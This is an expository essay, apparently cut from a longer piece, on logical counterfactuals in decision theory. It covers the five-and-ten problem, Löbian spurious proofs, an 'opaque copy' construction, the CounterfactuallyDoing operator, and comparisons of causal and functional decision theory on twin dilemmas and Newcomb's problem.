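Some suppositions can be proved impossible within the theory. Suppose a driver overtakes on a hill, and someone says that there would have been a collision if another car had been coming. The driver can answer that the road is one-way, so no car could have been coming. In Thielscher's version, the status of the road affects the traffic, but not the reverse. Supposing an oncoming car therefore creates an inconsistency that no permitted effect can remove, which proves that the modification is impossible.

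A more recent approach starts from Lewis's closest worlds. Aguilera-Ventura, Liu and colleagues (2025), in *A Non-Interventionist Approach to Causal Reasoning based on Lewisian Counterfactuals*, describe each possible state by two components, a list of basic facts and a "causal base" of rules. One state is at least as close to the actual state as another if

- it keeps every actual rule that the other keeps, and
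- it differs from the actual facts only where the other also differs.

In one example, pressing key 3 in a video game makes a character jump. The player is pressing nothing and the character is standing still. If we suppose that the player pressed key 3, we can either keep the rule and let the character jump, which changes an extra fact, or leave the character standing and drop the rule. Neither resulting state is closer to the actual one, so the character might jump. If we also suppose that the rule still holds, the character would jump.

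Dropping a rule like this makes precise what Lewis called a "small miracle", a minor violation of the laws that lets the supposition come true. The comparison depends on which formulas are in the causal base, so two logically equivalent bases can give different results. This dependence looked like a defect in the receipt example, but it is deliberate here because the way we write the base records which statements are rules.

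Bochman, in *On Laws and Counterfactuals in Causal Reasoning*, gives a reason to start with causal rules. These rules are enough to define counterfactuals, but two sets of rules can yield the same counterfactuals and still support different claims about what actually caused what.

We could describe the five-and-ten problem in either framework by listing the agent's action among the facts that may change and the payoffs among the rules to keep. Supposing that the agent takes the ten then gives $10. But this description omits the agent's source code. If we add the code to the fluent calculus description and let it influence the action, but not the other way around, the theory rejects A() = 10 just as it rejects the oncoming car on the one-way street. Aguilera-Ventura and colleagues' framework could allow a small miracle in the agent, but only if the link from code to action is one of the rules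 that we may drop. In PA, that link follows from the general laws of arithmetic. For Newcomb's problem, we would also have to say whether the action influences the prediction. Both frameworks can express either answer, but we have to include it in the description before the reasoning starts.

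## Replacing the agent with an opaque copy

If we describe the two bills without the agent's source code, we get the right payoff for taking the ten, but the problem returns when we add the code back. We can instead keep the code and all of arithmetic, and change what the payoff depends on. The agent's program still returns 5, but the universe now computes the payoff from the action of a stand-in, which the theory does not determine.

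People may do something similar when they imagine their own alternatives. In the comments on abramdemski and Garrabrant, one reader said that he could think about choosing the worse of two actions only by being "selectively blind" to details such as the fact that he would never choose it. Demski replied that many people share this intuition, and that the problem is formalizing the blindness so that it reliably gives good results. Replacing the agent with an opaque copy hides a single fact, that the stand-in does what the agent does.

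### The construction

Let T be a theory that includes PA, proves A() = 5, and has the actual world as a model. In the universe program, write a new symbol c wherever the program calls A(). The payoff needs a new symbol as well, because T already proves that the original program returns 5. Let U, without parentheses, be the payoff of the rewritten universe. For the two bills, we add three axioms to T:

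- c = 5 or c = 10;
- if c = 10 then U = 10;
- if c = 5 then U = 5.

Call the new theory T*. It specifies which actions are available and what each one pays, but not which action the copy takes.

The actual world is still a model of T* if we let c and U both be 5. The axioms of T don't mention the new symbols, so they remain true, and the three new axioms are true as well.

The sentence c = 10 is also consistent with T*:

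1. T is consistent, so it has a model. Choose any model of T.
2. Let c and U both be 10 in that model, and change nothing else.
3. The axioms of T remain true because they don't mention c or U.
4. The three new axioms are true, and so is c = 10.
5. T* with the extra axiom c = 10 therefore has a model, so it is consistent.

Step 3 still works if PA's induction axioms also cover properties that mention c or U, because in this model both symbols are just other names for 10.

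We can reach the same conclusion without models. If someone derived a contradiction from T* and c = 10, we could replace c and U with the number 10 throughout the derivation. The added axioms would become trivial truths, such as "10 = 5 or 10 = 10", so we would have a derivation of a contradiction from T alone.

T* with c = 10 still proves A() = 5. It describes a situation in which the agent's program returns 5 and the universe responds as if it had returned 10. It omits the link between the agent's code and the action the universe responds to.

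Several early posts contain related ideas. *Towards a New Decision Theory* considers what follows if every program that calls the agent's subroutine receives one output instead of another, and traces the effects through the rest of each program's run. A commenter on *Controlling Constant Programs* suggested simulating the universe once for each action, replacing the call to the agent with that action.

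The discussion under *Difference between CDT and ADT/UDT as constant programs* comes closer to using a new symbol. (CDT is causal decision theory, which evaluates an action by what it causes.) There, an agent evaluates U() but spends at most L steps on each function that U() calls. If a function takes longer, the agent treats its output as a new variable. This gives a formula for the payoff in terms of these variables, one of which stands for the agent's own output. The agent chooses the value of that variable that gives the highest payoff, and assigns probabilities to the values of any other variables in the formula.

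The copy works much like an intervention in a causal network, which Eisenstat said had no good equivalent in logic. *A causal modeling perspective on decision theory* (2026) explains that to intervene on a variable in a model made of equations, we delete its equation and replace the variable with a constant in all the others. In the Smoking Lesion, intervening on whether a person smokes leaves the lesion unchanged, and the model recalculates the risk of cancer from the lesion and the new smoking status. Setting a variable to the value it already had changes nothing, just as setting c to 5 gives the actual payoff. But T has no separate equation for A() to delete, so the opaque copy leaves the theorem A() = 5 in place and disconnects it from the payoff.

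### The two bills without a spurious proof

In T*, "if c = 10 then U = 10" is an axiom. In a more complicated universe, we would have to calculate the payoff. Once we substitute a particular action for c, the rewritten universe is a program with no unknowns, so if it halts, PA proves what it returns.

The spurious conditional "if c = 10 then U = 0" has no proof of any length, because it is false in the model where c and U are both 10.

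Now let Demski and Garrabrant's agent search for proofs in T* of sentences of the form "if c = 5 then U = x, and if c = 10 then U = y". As before, it takes the five if it finds a proof with x greater than y, and otherwise takes the ten. The Löbian argument for x = 5 and y = 0 now fails. If the sentence with these values has a proof, the agent still finds it and returns 5, so A() = 10 is false. In the original argument, this made the conditional about the ten true, but here the conditional is about c, and A() returning 5 doesn't rule out c = 10. The only provable payoffs are x = 5 and y = 10, so the agent takes the ten.

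This agent returns 10, so in the actual world c is now 10, and c = 5 is the counterfactual. The consistency proof still works because it never used the value of A(). The agent could even prove that it will take the ten, and it could still compare the two actions, because a theorem about A() doesn't refute any sentence about c. An agent that follows the chicken rule can't have this much self-knowledge, which was Benson-Tilsen's complaint about the rule.

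The copy also changes the answer in Eisenstat's example, where action 1 yields 10 if PA is consistent and 0 otherwise. His proof that action 1 yields 0 began by inferring from the action that the agent's proof search had succeeded, but the sentence c = 1 implies nothing about any search. If T is PA, the payoff is 10 in some models with c = 1 and 0 in others, so T gives no definite answer. If T also includes the axiom that PA is consistent, it proves that action 1 yields 10.

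### Stating that the copy is a copy

In the actual world, c and A() have the same value, so "c = A()" is true. It may seem harmless to add a true axiom, especially one that only says what c was meant to be. But suppose T proves A() = 5, as it did at the start:

1. With the new axiom, T* proves c = 5.
2. It therefore refutes c = 10, and no model is left in which the copy takes the ten.
3. Every conditional that begins "if c = 10" is now provable, including "if c = 10 then U = 0".

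The axiom turns c into an abbreviation for A(). Logicians call this an extension by definitions. Every theorem about c translates into a theorem about A(), so the Löbian argument works again for an agent that searches for proofs in this theory.

Other true axioms can cause the same problem without mentioning A(). Suppose we add "U = U()", meaning that the rewritten universe pays the same amount as the original. T proves U() = 5, so U is 5 and c can't be 10. An axiom that the copy's receipt shows $5 would have the same effect if the theory also required receipts to be accurate.

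To test whether we can add a sentence about c and still suppose c = 10, we replace c and U with 10 throughout the sentence. If T doesn't refute the result, the sentence is safe. "c = A()" fails because it becomes "10 = A()", which T refutes.

A theory can equate two opaque symbols without fixing the value of either. If p stands for a predictor's output and no axiom gives its value, adding "p = c" still leaves one model in which both are 10 and another in which both are 5. An agent can therefore know that two programs agree without knowing what either returns. In *Difference between CDT and ADT/UDT as constant programs*, a separate part of the agent, the Correlator, compares source code to look for proofs that two functions have the same output.

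### What makes a copy opaque

The symbol c is opaque because nothing in the theory defines it. Even if we added every true sentence of arithmetic to T, the same argument would show that c = 10 is consistent with the extended theory.

A copy can also be an ordinary program that takes a long time to run. PA proves what such a program returns, but an agent with limited time may not find the proof. Nesov's *notion of preference in ambient control*, the sequel to his *Controlling Constant Programs*, uses this kind of opacity. He adds two symbols to the theory, A for the actual action and O for the actual outcome, and defines them by the programs that compute them. If the agent takes action 2, "A = 2" is a theorem, but the agent has to stop searching and act before it proves this.

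Nesov explains what goes wrong if the agent learns too much. Suppose a consistent agent knows that A = 2 and still has time to search. Like Slepnev's 2010 agent, it can then prove an arbitrarily high payoff for action 1, which it has ruled out, so it takes action 1, contradicting what it knew.

Learning the outcome causes the same problem, because an agent that knows that O = 1,000 and proves "if A = 1 then O = 500" has ruled out action 1. In these cases the agent loses what Nesov calls the "illusion of consistent consequences".

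A long running time gives little protection, since Löb's theorem can give a short proof of what a slow program returns. In the comments on abramdemski and Garrabrant, Garrabrant considered giving the agent a special proof system that cannot prove what the agent does, and asked how anyone would build one. Blocking a single sentence isn't enough, because a prover that doesn't draw every consequence of its theorems might never prove "I take 5" but still prove "I take 5 and 1 + 1 = 2", which suffices for a Löbian argument.

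With an oracle, a copy can have a complete definition and still be opaque to PA. For the agent that takes the five, consider this program:

```
B():
    if PA is inconsistent: return 10
    else: return A()
```

A halting oracle answers the question in the first line. PA is consistent, so B() returns 5, just as A() does. But PA can't prove that B() returns 5 without proving its own consistency, and B() returns 10 in the models of PA where "PA is inconsistent" is true. An agent that follows the chicken rule is opaque to PA for much the same reason.

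The drawback is that B() returns 10 only in those strange models. This does no harm with the two bills, because the ten still pays $10 there. In Eisenstat's universe, however, the wrong answer comes back. If B() is changed to return 1 when PA is inconsistent, action 1 pays 0 in every model where B() returns 1. A stronger theory doesn't help with this copy either, because PA with the axiom "PA is consistent" proves what B() returns, which leaves no model where it returns anything else.

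In that universe, where the agent actually takes action 2, the three copies compare as follows:

| What replaces the agent | Can PA prove what it does? | Models in which it takes action 1 | What PA proves about the payoff of action 1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| A symbol with no definition | No | Some where PA is consistent and some where it is not | Only that it is 10 or 0 |
| An ordinary program with a long run | Yes, but perhaps only with a long proof | None | Both that it is 10 and that it is 0 |
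| A program with an oracle, like B() | No | Only some where PA is inconsistent | That it is 0 |

It is therefore not enough to have no proof of what the copy does, because the remaining models must also be ones we want to reason about. Only the undefined symbol leaves a model with ordinary arithmetic in which the copy takes the other action.

### The CounterfactuallyDoing operator

The forum post that objected to inferring a payoff from one's own decision also proposed a replacement for the agent. This replacement is an ordinary program, and the theory can prove everything about it. The universe becomes a function that takes an agent as its input. Each agent takes two inputs of its own: a program to treat as itself, and a label for the decision it faces. With the variables renamed, the operator is:

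```
CounterfactuallyDoing(old_agent, chosen_situation, choice):
    define new_agent(self, situation):
        if situation = chosen_situation: return choice
        else: return old_agent(new_agent, situation)
    return new_agent
```

- The first line takes an agent, the label of one decision, and the choice we want to suppose.
- The second line begins the definition of a new agent, which takes the same two inputs as any other.
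- The third line makes the new agent return the supposed choice at that one decision, without any deliberation.
- The fourth line runs the old agent's code at every other decision, but gives it new_agent as the program to treat as itself. When that code reasons about its own behavior, it therefore takes the supposed choice into account.
- The last line returns the new program, which the universe can then run.

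To decide between the two bills, the agent searches for a proof of a sentence of the form "the universe pays x to the copy that takes the five and y to the copy that takes the ten". It then applies the same rule as before to the result.

The copy that takes the ten does nothing else, so a short calculation proves that it gets 10. The sentence "the universe pays 0 to the copy that takes the ten" is false, and PA refutes it regardless of what the original agent does. The Löbian argument doesn't apply because it needs a conditional with a false "if" clause, and none appears here. A second theory is also unnecessary, because both copies exist as programs in ordinary arithmetic.

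*Thoughts on the 5-10 Problem* has a very similar proposal. The agent numbers its decisions, and for each available action it considers a copy of itself that takes that action immediately when it reaches the current number. If the agent can prove that one of these copies has the highest expected utility, it takes that copy's action.

The spurious proof fails because the copy's action doesn't depend on what the agent's code returns. A commenter there concluded that it fails because the proof system doesn't have the agent's source code as an axiom. That explanation is stronger than necessary, since PA can analyze the code of any program, including the agent's.

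### A game with two choices

The operator's author tests it on a game with two decisions, labeled ChooseDesire and GetReward. The agent picks 5 or 10 at each and wins a prize if its choices match. Suppose that the prize is the amount chosen and that a mismatch pays nothing. At each decision, the agent follows the same rule as with the two bills. At ChooseDesire, it reasons as follows:

1. It considers a copy that picks 5 at ChooseDesire. At GetReward, this copy runs the agent's usual code and treats itself as the agent.
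2. That code considers two further copies. Both pick 5 at ChooseDesire, but one picks 5 at GetReward and the other picks 10. Since both choices are now fixed, the payoffs are easy to prove: 5 for the match and 0 for the mismatch. The copy from step 1 therefore picks 5 again and gets 5.
3. The agent also considers a copy that picks 10 at ChooseDesire. At GetReward, picking 5 would now pay 0 and picking 10 would pay 10. This copy finds no proof in favor of the 5, so it picks 10 and gets 10.
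4. The agent therefore can't prove that picking 5 at ChooseDesire is better, and it picks 10.

At GetReward, the agent reasons the same way. Each copy it considers has a fixed choice at GetReward and picks the matching amount at ChooseDesire. The agent again picks 10, so its choices match and it gets 10.

The fourth line of the operator is essential here. If the copy in step 1 treated the original agent as itself, it would reason at GetReward as though its choice at ChooseDesire were still open. It could then pick 10 after having picked 5.

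The author seems too optimistic in expecting sensible behavior from any reasonable kind of proof search. An agent might pick 5 by default, and pick 10 only after proving the exact payoff of each copy. To prove what the copy that starts with 5 gets, it has to prove that this copy's later search finds no reason to pick 10. That amounts to proving that PA has no contradiction up to roughly the length that the copy searches. The agent may not find such a proof within its own limit, in which case it would stay with 5. It could avoid this by accepting a proof that the copy gets at most 5, which is easy to find because a match on 5 never gives more.

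### Copies as commitments

In a later post, the same author illustrated the idea with a professor who wonders whether to slash his own car's tires. The author thinks the professor would imagine someone just like himself who has made the choice, then consider what happens next while ignoring why the choice was made. He would not reason that, because he is sensible, he would only do this for an excellent reason and the result would therefore be good. On this reading, CounterfactuallyDoing creates an agent that has already committed to one choice.

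The author also admits that the proposal needs an extra assumption. Consider a Prisoner's Dilemma in which each program can read the other's source code, and the opponent cooperates only if its cooperation makes the other program cooperate. Every copy the agent considers has a fixed choice that the opponent can't influence, so the opponent defects against all of them. The agent concludes that it should defect too. But the original agent doesn't have a fixed choice, so it may lose the opponent's cooperation by reasoning this way.

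As a remedy, the author requires other agents to treat a commitment and a live decision alike when they read source code. The author argues that an opponent who refuses to cooperate with committed cooperators gives nobody a reason to commit to cooperating. The complaint is reasonable, but the agent still has to play against that opponent. The author calls the operator "one possible resolution" and expects any other solution to need an added constraint too.

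A related limitation is that the undefined symbol c, unlike a program, has no code for an opponent to read. Replacing each call to A() with c therefore describes the whole problem only if the universe uses nothing about the agent except its output.

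## Does the opaque copy assume the hard part?

Even if the universe uses nothing about the agent except its output, we still have to decide where to write c. This is easy with the two bills, because the agent appears in U() only through the calls to A(). Other universes contain twins, simulations and predictors, and it isn't obvious which of these the copy should also replace. *Decisions with Non-Logical Counterfactuals* is a forum post whose author hoped to avoid supposing contradictory facts of logic. A commenter on the post thought that the problem of logical counterfactuals is the same as the problem of what it means to replace every instance of a program inside a larger one, when some instances may be modified but logically equivalent.

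Set out in steps, the objection is:

1. To build the counterfactual theory, we must choose which parts of the world the copy replaces.
2. Different choices give different theories. These are all consistent and all have the actual world as a model, but they can disagree about which action is best.
3. Consistency therefore can't tell us which choice is correct.
4. The correct choice replaces exactly the parts whose output depends on the agent's decision.
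5. To know what depends on the decision, we must know what would have been different if the agent had decided otherwise. But this is what the counterfactual theory was supposed to tell us.

Step 1 is hard to deny, but convenient notation can hide it. In *Controlling Constant Programs*, Nesov writes Newcomb's problem as a function of the agent's action, and a separate program inside the function computes the prediction. This makes it easy to vary the action while leaving the prediction fixed, even though the payoff depends on both. Nesov calls this "explicit dependence bias". His remedy is to substitute the agent's code into the function, ignore where the pieces were joined, and work out all the dependencies from scratch. That removes the bias, but we then have to find the dependencies ourselves.

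### One twin or both

Suppose two identical deterministic programs, A() and O(), play a Prisoner's Dilemma once, without communicating. In the version that Soares and Fallenstein (2014), in *Toward Idealized Decision Theory*, use, each player gets 2 if both cooperate and 1 if both defect. If they differ, the defector gets 3 and the cooperator gets 0. Let payoff(x, y) be what a player gets for playing x against y. The universe is then:

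```
U():
    return payoff(A(), O())
```

If c replaces only the call to A(), the payoff becomes payoff(c, O()). When the twins actually defect, the theory T proves that O() defects, so cooperating would yield 0 and defecting yields 1. When the twins actually cooperate, cooperating yields 2 and defecting would yield 3. In both cases defecting is better by 1.

If c replaces both calls, the payoff becomes payoff(c, c). Cooperating then pays 2 and defecting pays 1, so cooperating is better.

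Both theories are consistent and have the actual world as a model, for the same reasons as with the two bills. When c is the agent's actual move, the two formulas give the same payoff, since the twins do act alike. Step 2 of the objection is therefore correct.

Causal decision theory (CDT) changes one twin's move and holds the other's fixed, because neither move causes the other. An agent can work out what CDT recommends without knowing what the twin will do. If the twin cooperates with probability p, the expected payoff is 2p for cooperating and 2p + 1 for defecting, so defecting is better for every p.

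*Functional Decision Theory* (Yudkowsky and Soares 2017) defends the other answer. Under functional decision theory (FDT), an agent chooses the output of its decision function that would have the best results, whereas under CDT it chooses the physical act that would. The twin computes the same function, so a different output would change both moves, and the agent cooperates.

The agent can't learn from experience which theory is right. All theories of this kind give the same outcome for the action it actually takes, because they all have the actual world as a model. An agent that replaces one twin defects and receives the 1 it expected, and one that replaces both cooperates and receives the 2 it expected. Neither observes what it would have received for the other move.

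We could instead compare different agents. Pairs of cooperators earn more than pairs of defectors, but this comparison changes both twins, so it already favors one of our two theories. Soares and Fallenstein describe two interventions that a programmer could actually carry out. A programmer who can edit one program after the copying should make it defect, while one who writes the program before the copying should make it cooperate. Each theory correctly describes one of these interventions. But nobody edits an agent while it deliberates, so neither intervention settles what the agent should suppose.

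Soares and Fallenstein think that it should cooperate even then, since its opponent is guaranteed to make the same move. The philosopher Wolfgang Schwarz calls such advice insane in *On Functional Decision Theory*, but admits that neither side can prove its judgment from neutral premises.

Asking which theory changes less also doesn't help. As with the receipt, we can keep either the move the twin actually makes or the fact that the twins move alike.

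A more cautious approach gives each twin its own opaque symbol, c for the agent and d for the other player. The theory then doesn't determine the payoff of either move, since cooperating yields 2 or 0 and defecting yields 3 or 1, depending on d. Adding the axiom d = c leads to cooperation, while adding an axiom that fixes the value of d leads to defection. The missing information now has to come from an axiom about d, which makes it easy to see, but we still have to choose the axiom.

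### A predictor with its own code

According to Yudkowsky and Soares, David Lewis showed in 1979 that the twin dilemma has the same structure as Newcomb's problem. But the second instance of the agent is harder to find in Newcomb's problem, because the predictor can run code quite different from the agent's.

Let P() be the predictor's program, and suppose that P() and A() both return "one box", meaning only the second box. The predictor puts $1,000,000 in that box, and the agent receives it. We could write c in two places in the universe, so there are four possible theories.

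| What c replaces | Payoff if c is "one box" | Payoff if c is "both boxes" |
|---|---|---|
| The action only | $1,000,000 | $1,001,000 |
| The action and the prediction | $1,000,000 | $1,000 |
| The prediction only | $1,000,000 | $0 |
| Neither | $1,000,000 | $1,000,000 |

The "one box" column is the same in every row because the agent actually takes one box. Nobody would defend the last two rows as an account of the agent's options, but both theories are consistent and have the actual world as a model. We can exclude them by requiring that c always replace the agent's own action. The theories that give the CDT and FDT answers both meet this requirement, and a universe with n further places to write c has 2ⁿ theories that meet it.

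The predictor in Yudkowsky and Soares's version is right only 99 percent of the time. If the prediction changes with the action, taking one box is worth $990,000 on average and taking both is worth $11,000. If the prediction stays fixed, taking both is always worth $1,000 more. Because the predictor sometimes makes mistakes, we have to write c in place of the part of its reasoning that represents the agent, rather than the whole prediction, and leave the source of its errors unchanged.

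Supporters of FDT also have to explain why they don't replace more. In Yudkowsky and Soares's version of the Smoking Lesion, smoking is worth $1,000 and avoiding a fatal cancer is worth $1,000,000. The cancer develops in 99 percent of people with the lesion and 1 percent of people without it. Suppose everyone with the lesion smokes and nobody else does. If c replaced the lesion as well as the act, refraining would be worth $990,000 and smoking would be worth $11,000. These are the same figures as in Newcomb's problem, yet FDT tells the agent to smoke because it treats the lesion as fixed.

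Yudkowsky and Soares justify this on the grounds that the predictor builds a model of the agent and works out its decision, whereas the lesion evaluates nothing. They compare the agent and the predictor to two working calculators on opposite sides of the globe, both adding 6288 and 1048. Both calculators must show 7336, even if they differ in design. If both are also pink, the color of one doesn't depend on the color of the other.

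This suggests a way to answer step 5. The claim that two systems compute the same function doesn't look like a counterfactual. If we could recognize such systems by a mechanical rule, we could decide what to replace without first knowing what would have happened.

### Rules for finding the copies

A find-and-replace rule could look for exact copies of the agent's code. This would find the twin but miss the predictor, and it would also miss a copy in which one variable had been renamed. Soares and Fallenstein ask how an agent could recognize its own algorithm if someone had obfuscated it or written it in a foreign programming language.

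A description of the physical world may contain no program text to search. In the discussion of *Decisions with Non-Logical Counterfactuals*, the commenter imagined a world that was a Game of Life grid, whose cells switch on and off by a few simple rules. People can build computers inside such a grid. The commenter asked what would count as a subprogram of the grid, and whether the same definition would pick out subprograms of the programs running on those computers.

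We could ignore the text and replace everything that T proves equal to A(). This catches the predictor, but it catches too much besides. Suppose that the agent takes the five-dollar bill and that W() is a program that counts the money already in its wallet:

```
U():
    return A() + W()
```

If the wallet holds $5, the agent ends up with $10. T proves that A() and W() both return 5 and are therefore equal, so the rule replaces both, and the payoff becomes c + c. According to the rule, the agent would have had $20 if it had taken the ten, as if choosing the larger bill would also have put more money in its wallet. The right answer is $15. If the wallet had held $6, the rule would have left W() alone and correctly given $16. The rule also replaces the number 5 itself wherever it occurs in the description of the world.

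T can prove two programs equal by working out what each one returns, even if they aren't really similar. *Difference between CDT and ADT/UDT as constant programs* tries to exclude such cases by limiting both how long the agent may run a function and how long its proofs of similarity may be. If the agent takes a long time to run, a short proof comparing source code may match it with its twin, while no proof that short matches it with the wallet.

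How well this works depends on the limits. If a predictor uses a clever shortcut, a proof that it agrees with the agent could be too long to find. Löb's theorem may also give a short proof that the agent returns 5. Eisenstat's counterexamples showed that proof length is a poor guide to what influences what.

A better idea is to compare programs on many inputs. Suppose the agent is a function that takes a problem description and returns an action. It might return 5 here and something else in another problem. The number 5 never changes, and the wallet program doesn't respond to problem descriptions, so neither computes the agent's function. An FDT agent uses this idea when it supposes that its decision function has a different output on a particular input.

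The main difficulty is that a predictor may be right about the agent in Newcomb's problem and wrong about it in every other problem. Such a predictor doesn't compute the agent's function, yet we would still want to replace its prediction in Newcomb's problem. A lesser difficulty is that no general procedure can decide whether two programs agree on every input.

An opponent can also depend on the agent without matching it. Soares and Fallenstein consider one that copies the agent's move 80 percent of the time and does the opposite otherwise. If we let the opponent's move vary with c, cooperating is worth 0.8 × 2 + 0.2 × 0 = 1.6 and defecting is worth 0.8 × 1 + 0.2 × 3 = 1.4, so the agent should cooperate. If we keep the opponent's move fixed, it should defect. A rule that only detects equal outputs will miss an opponent that always does the opposite, even though that opponent's move depends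 completely on the agent's.

If we replace anything that T proves to be some function of A(), whether or not the two are equal, the contents of the wallet depend on the bill again. Any number can be written as a function of any other number. When A() is 5, for example, the $6 in the wallet is A() + 1.

### Rewriting the universe first

We could also find hidden copies of A() by rewriting U() as any program that T proves equivalent to it, then replacing the exact copies of A() in the new version. In Newcomb's problem, we could rewrite P() as A() first, and the prediction would then change with the action.

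The author of *Decisions with Non-Logical Counterfactuals* pointed out in the comments that this allows far too much. For the agent that takes the five, consider the program

- U() − 2 × (A() − 5).

Since A() is 5, the added term is zero, and T proves that this program returns the same payoff as U(). If we replace every copy of A() with 10, the part that came from U() returns 10, the added term subtracts 10, and the total is 0. This wrongly implies that taking the ten would have paid nothing. By choosing a number other than 2, we can get any payoff we like.

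The commenter had argued that two statements are logically equivalent. With our numbers, they are:

- T proves "if A() = 10 then U() = 0".
- T proves U() equivalent to some program that returns 0 once we replace its exact copies of A() with 10.

When T refutes A() = 10, both statements are true no matter what the ten pays. Find-and-replace with unlimited rewriting is therefore the material conditional in another form, so it produces the same spurious counterfactuals.

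The author suggested a narrower rule, which replaces only subprograms that T proves equivalent to A() and cannot add new terms. It therefore leaves a universe unchanged if nothing in it is equivalent to A(). It blocks the term that subtracts 10, but still replaces the wallet.

The author wanted to avoid suppositions that contradict each other, and regarded identifying copies as a separate problem that FDT shares, since an FDT agent would also have to find its own function inside a Game of Life grid if something there computed it. The commenter thought the two problems were the same.

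The author seems right as long as the list of places to write c is fixed. The counterfactual theory is then consistent whichever list we use, even a badly chosen one, so avoiding contradiction and finding the copies are separate tasks. But the commenter is right about one natural way of finding the copies. Unlimited rewriting finds every hidden instance of the agent, but it also brings back the contradictions.

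Proof search has the opposite strengths. Soares and Fallenstein note that an agent that searches for proofs about its own action never has to locate itself in the world. In the twin dilemma, it first looks for a proof that one of its moves yields 3, and finds none, because the twin would make the same move. It then looks for a proof that some move yields 2, finds one for cooperating, and cooperates. Any proof about the payoff uses the fact that the twins are identical wherever it needs to. But once the theory refutes an action, proof search can't determine what that action would have yielded. The opaque copy handles refuted actions, but someone has to supply the list of copies.

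Some programs may be related to the agent without containing any version of it. Suppose that the agent and its opponent have nothing in common except that each cooperates if a certain mathematical sentence has a proof. To connect their moves, we would reason from the agent's cooperation back to the existence of the proof, and from there to the opponent's cooperation. We can't reason this way with the opaque copy, because c = "cooperate" implies nothing about proofs. That was an advantage in Eisenstat's example but is less clearly one here, although one could also say that the agent doesn't influence this opponent.

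Even with a perfect detector of the agent's function, people could disagree about which of the programs that compute it to replace. Schwarz imagines someone who is deciding whether to have children, knowing that doing so would make his life miserable. He has reason to believe that his father faced the same choice and followed FDT, and he greatly values existing, even miserably. If we replace only his own decision, he should not have children. If we replace his father's as well, deciding against children means he probably wouldn't exist, so under FDT he should have them. Two people run the same decision function here, as in the twin dilemma, but many readers who would replace both decisions in that case may hesitate to do so in this one.

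None of these failures proves a good rule is impossible, but they make steps 4 and 5 more plausible, because we rejected each rule by judging what would really have changed. We knew the wallet rule was wrong because we already knew that taking a different bill would not have altered the money in the wallet.

### Dependence as part of the problem

Defenders can accept all of this and reply that the dependencies belong to the description of the decision problem. Applying CDT also requires specifying what causes what, and few people conclude from this that causal reasoning is empty.

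A causal graph of the twin dilemma has one node for each player's move, with arrows from both to the payoff. CDT sets one of these nodes and leaves the other alone. Soares and Fallenstein propose adding a node for the algorithm A(), with arrows to both moves. To evaluate cooperation, they set this node to "cooperate" and recompute everything downstream, so both players cooperate and the payoff is 2. The arrows from the algorithm's node serve the same purpose as our list of places to write c.

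Soares and Fallenstein don't claim to know how to draw a graph with nodes for algorithms in general. If an agent's model of the world describes molecules, something has to pick out the algorithms that those molecules implement. CDT also has this problem, in an easier form, because an agent's action results from many transistors, which can overheat if the agent thinks too hard. Soares and Fallenstein also lack a general account of how changing one algorithm's node should affect the nodes of others, such as a program that acts on an imperfect model of the agent.

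Yudkowsky and Soares state FDT in almost the same form. Let F be a variable in the agent's model that stands for the output of its own decision function, let V be the value of the outcome, and let G be a graph of what depends on what. The agent chooses the action a with the highest value of

- E(V | do(F = a)),

the expected value of V after an intervention that sets F to a and recomputes what lies downstream in G. CDT has the same formula with the physical act in place of F.

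They would have preferred an operator that could suppose any logical sentence to be true. With it, one could ask how likely the Riemann hypothesis would be if the twin prime conjecture were false. They don't know how to define this operator, so their theory requires the graph as an input, just as CDT requires a causal graph.

Vanessa Kosoy's formalism for comparing decision theories assumes even more. It takes as given a probability distribution over outcomes for each policy the agent could follow, and each distribution must give all its weight to outcomes in which the agent's behavior fits the policy. FDT and CDT use the same decision rule, but CDT also restricts how the distributions for different policies may differ. This setup is enough to prove theorems about when the two theories agree, but it doesn't explain where the distributions come from. Kosoy considers it unclear how to define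 logical counterfactuals rigorously.

The reply is fair if we already have a list of dependencies. With the opaque copy, the counterfactual theory then stays consistent, contains no spurious proof about the ten, and lets us calculate payoffs that nobody wrote into the list. We can assume that a prediction changes with the action without assuming the payoff of each action, which may take a long calculation to find. The construction is circular only if we expect it to find the dependencies too.

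But finding them was part of the original problem. The agent in Slepnev's setup has only the source code of A() and U(). A designer who has to add a graph has done the part of the reasoning that decision theorists disagree about.

The comparison with causal graphs is also imperfect. Yudkowsky and Soares use Judea Pearl's work on causal models in their formula, and they credit him with a compelling account of how to infer causal structure from observation and experiment. They know of no such account for logical dependence, and call its absence "perhaps the largest open problem" for FDT.

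It is hard to see what the experiment would be. Researchers could in principle test whether smoking causes cancer by randomly assigning people to smoke. They can't make A() return something at random, because a program with a random output is not A(). They could run a second program that takes both boxes and see what the predictor does, but the result is evidence about A() only if we already know how the predictor's response to one program relates to its response to the other.

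Yudkowsky and Soares meet the same obstacle when they consider a variant of FDT that avoids impossible suppositions. In this variant, the agent asks what would happen if it used a different decision function, which is possible and so creates no contradiction. In Newcomb's problem, however, the predictor has modeled the function the agent really uses. For the prediction to change with the action, the agent must imagine that everyone who models its real function predicts as though that function behaved like the substitute. To imagine this, it needs to know how the predictor would respond if the real function had a different output, which is the impossible supposition it was trying to avoid.

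They are still optimistic, and call the difficulty technical rather than philosophical. Mathematicians reason comfortably about unproved conjectures that may turn out to be contradictory. People can often tell when someone is predicting them, and think about how their choices bear on the prediction. An FDT agent only has to answer narrow questions of this kind, which may be easier than developing a general theory of impossible suppositions. This is some reason to expect that a workable heuristic exists, but it doesn't give us a rule for distinguishing the predictor from the wallet.

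Schwarz is more critical of the missing account, but the opaque copy avoids two of the problems he raises. First, mathematicians who suppose a falsehood accept whatever follows from it, as in a proof by contradiction, so supposing a false output for FDT would make every outcome follow. Second, a reasoner who supposed the false output while remaining certain of arithmetic would have incoherent probabilities. A supposition about c avoids both problems because it contradicts nothing in the theory, so an agent can assign ordinary probabilities to what would happen.

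His question about what to hold fixed is harder to answer. Suppose FDT returns one action for Monday's problem and another for Tuesday's. When the agent supposes a different output on Monday, should it hold Tuesday's output fixed? If not, it might choose an action on Monday because of the benefits of a different action on Tuesday. As with the twins, we have to supply the answer ourselves, because the opaque copy can represent either one. We can write c only in Monday's problem, which holds Tuesday's output fixed, or introduce a linked symbol for Tuesday's, which lets it change.

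### Is the copy only a causal intervention?

A commenter made a related criticism of the CounterfactuallyDoing operator, which makes a copy of the agent with one choice fixed. The commenter agreed that this solves the five-and-ten problem but called it "basically CDT", because fixing the choice amounts to a causal "do" operation. The commenter doubted that it would work on harder problems that people had designed proof-based decision theories to solve. One of these is the absent-minded driver problem, in which a driver comes to two identical exits in turn and can't remember at the second whether he has already passed the first.

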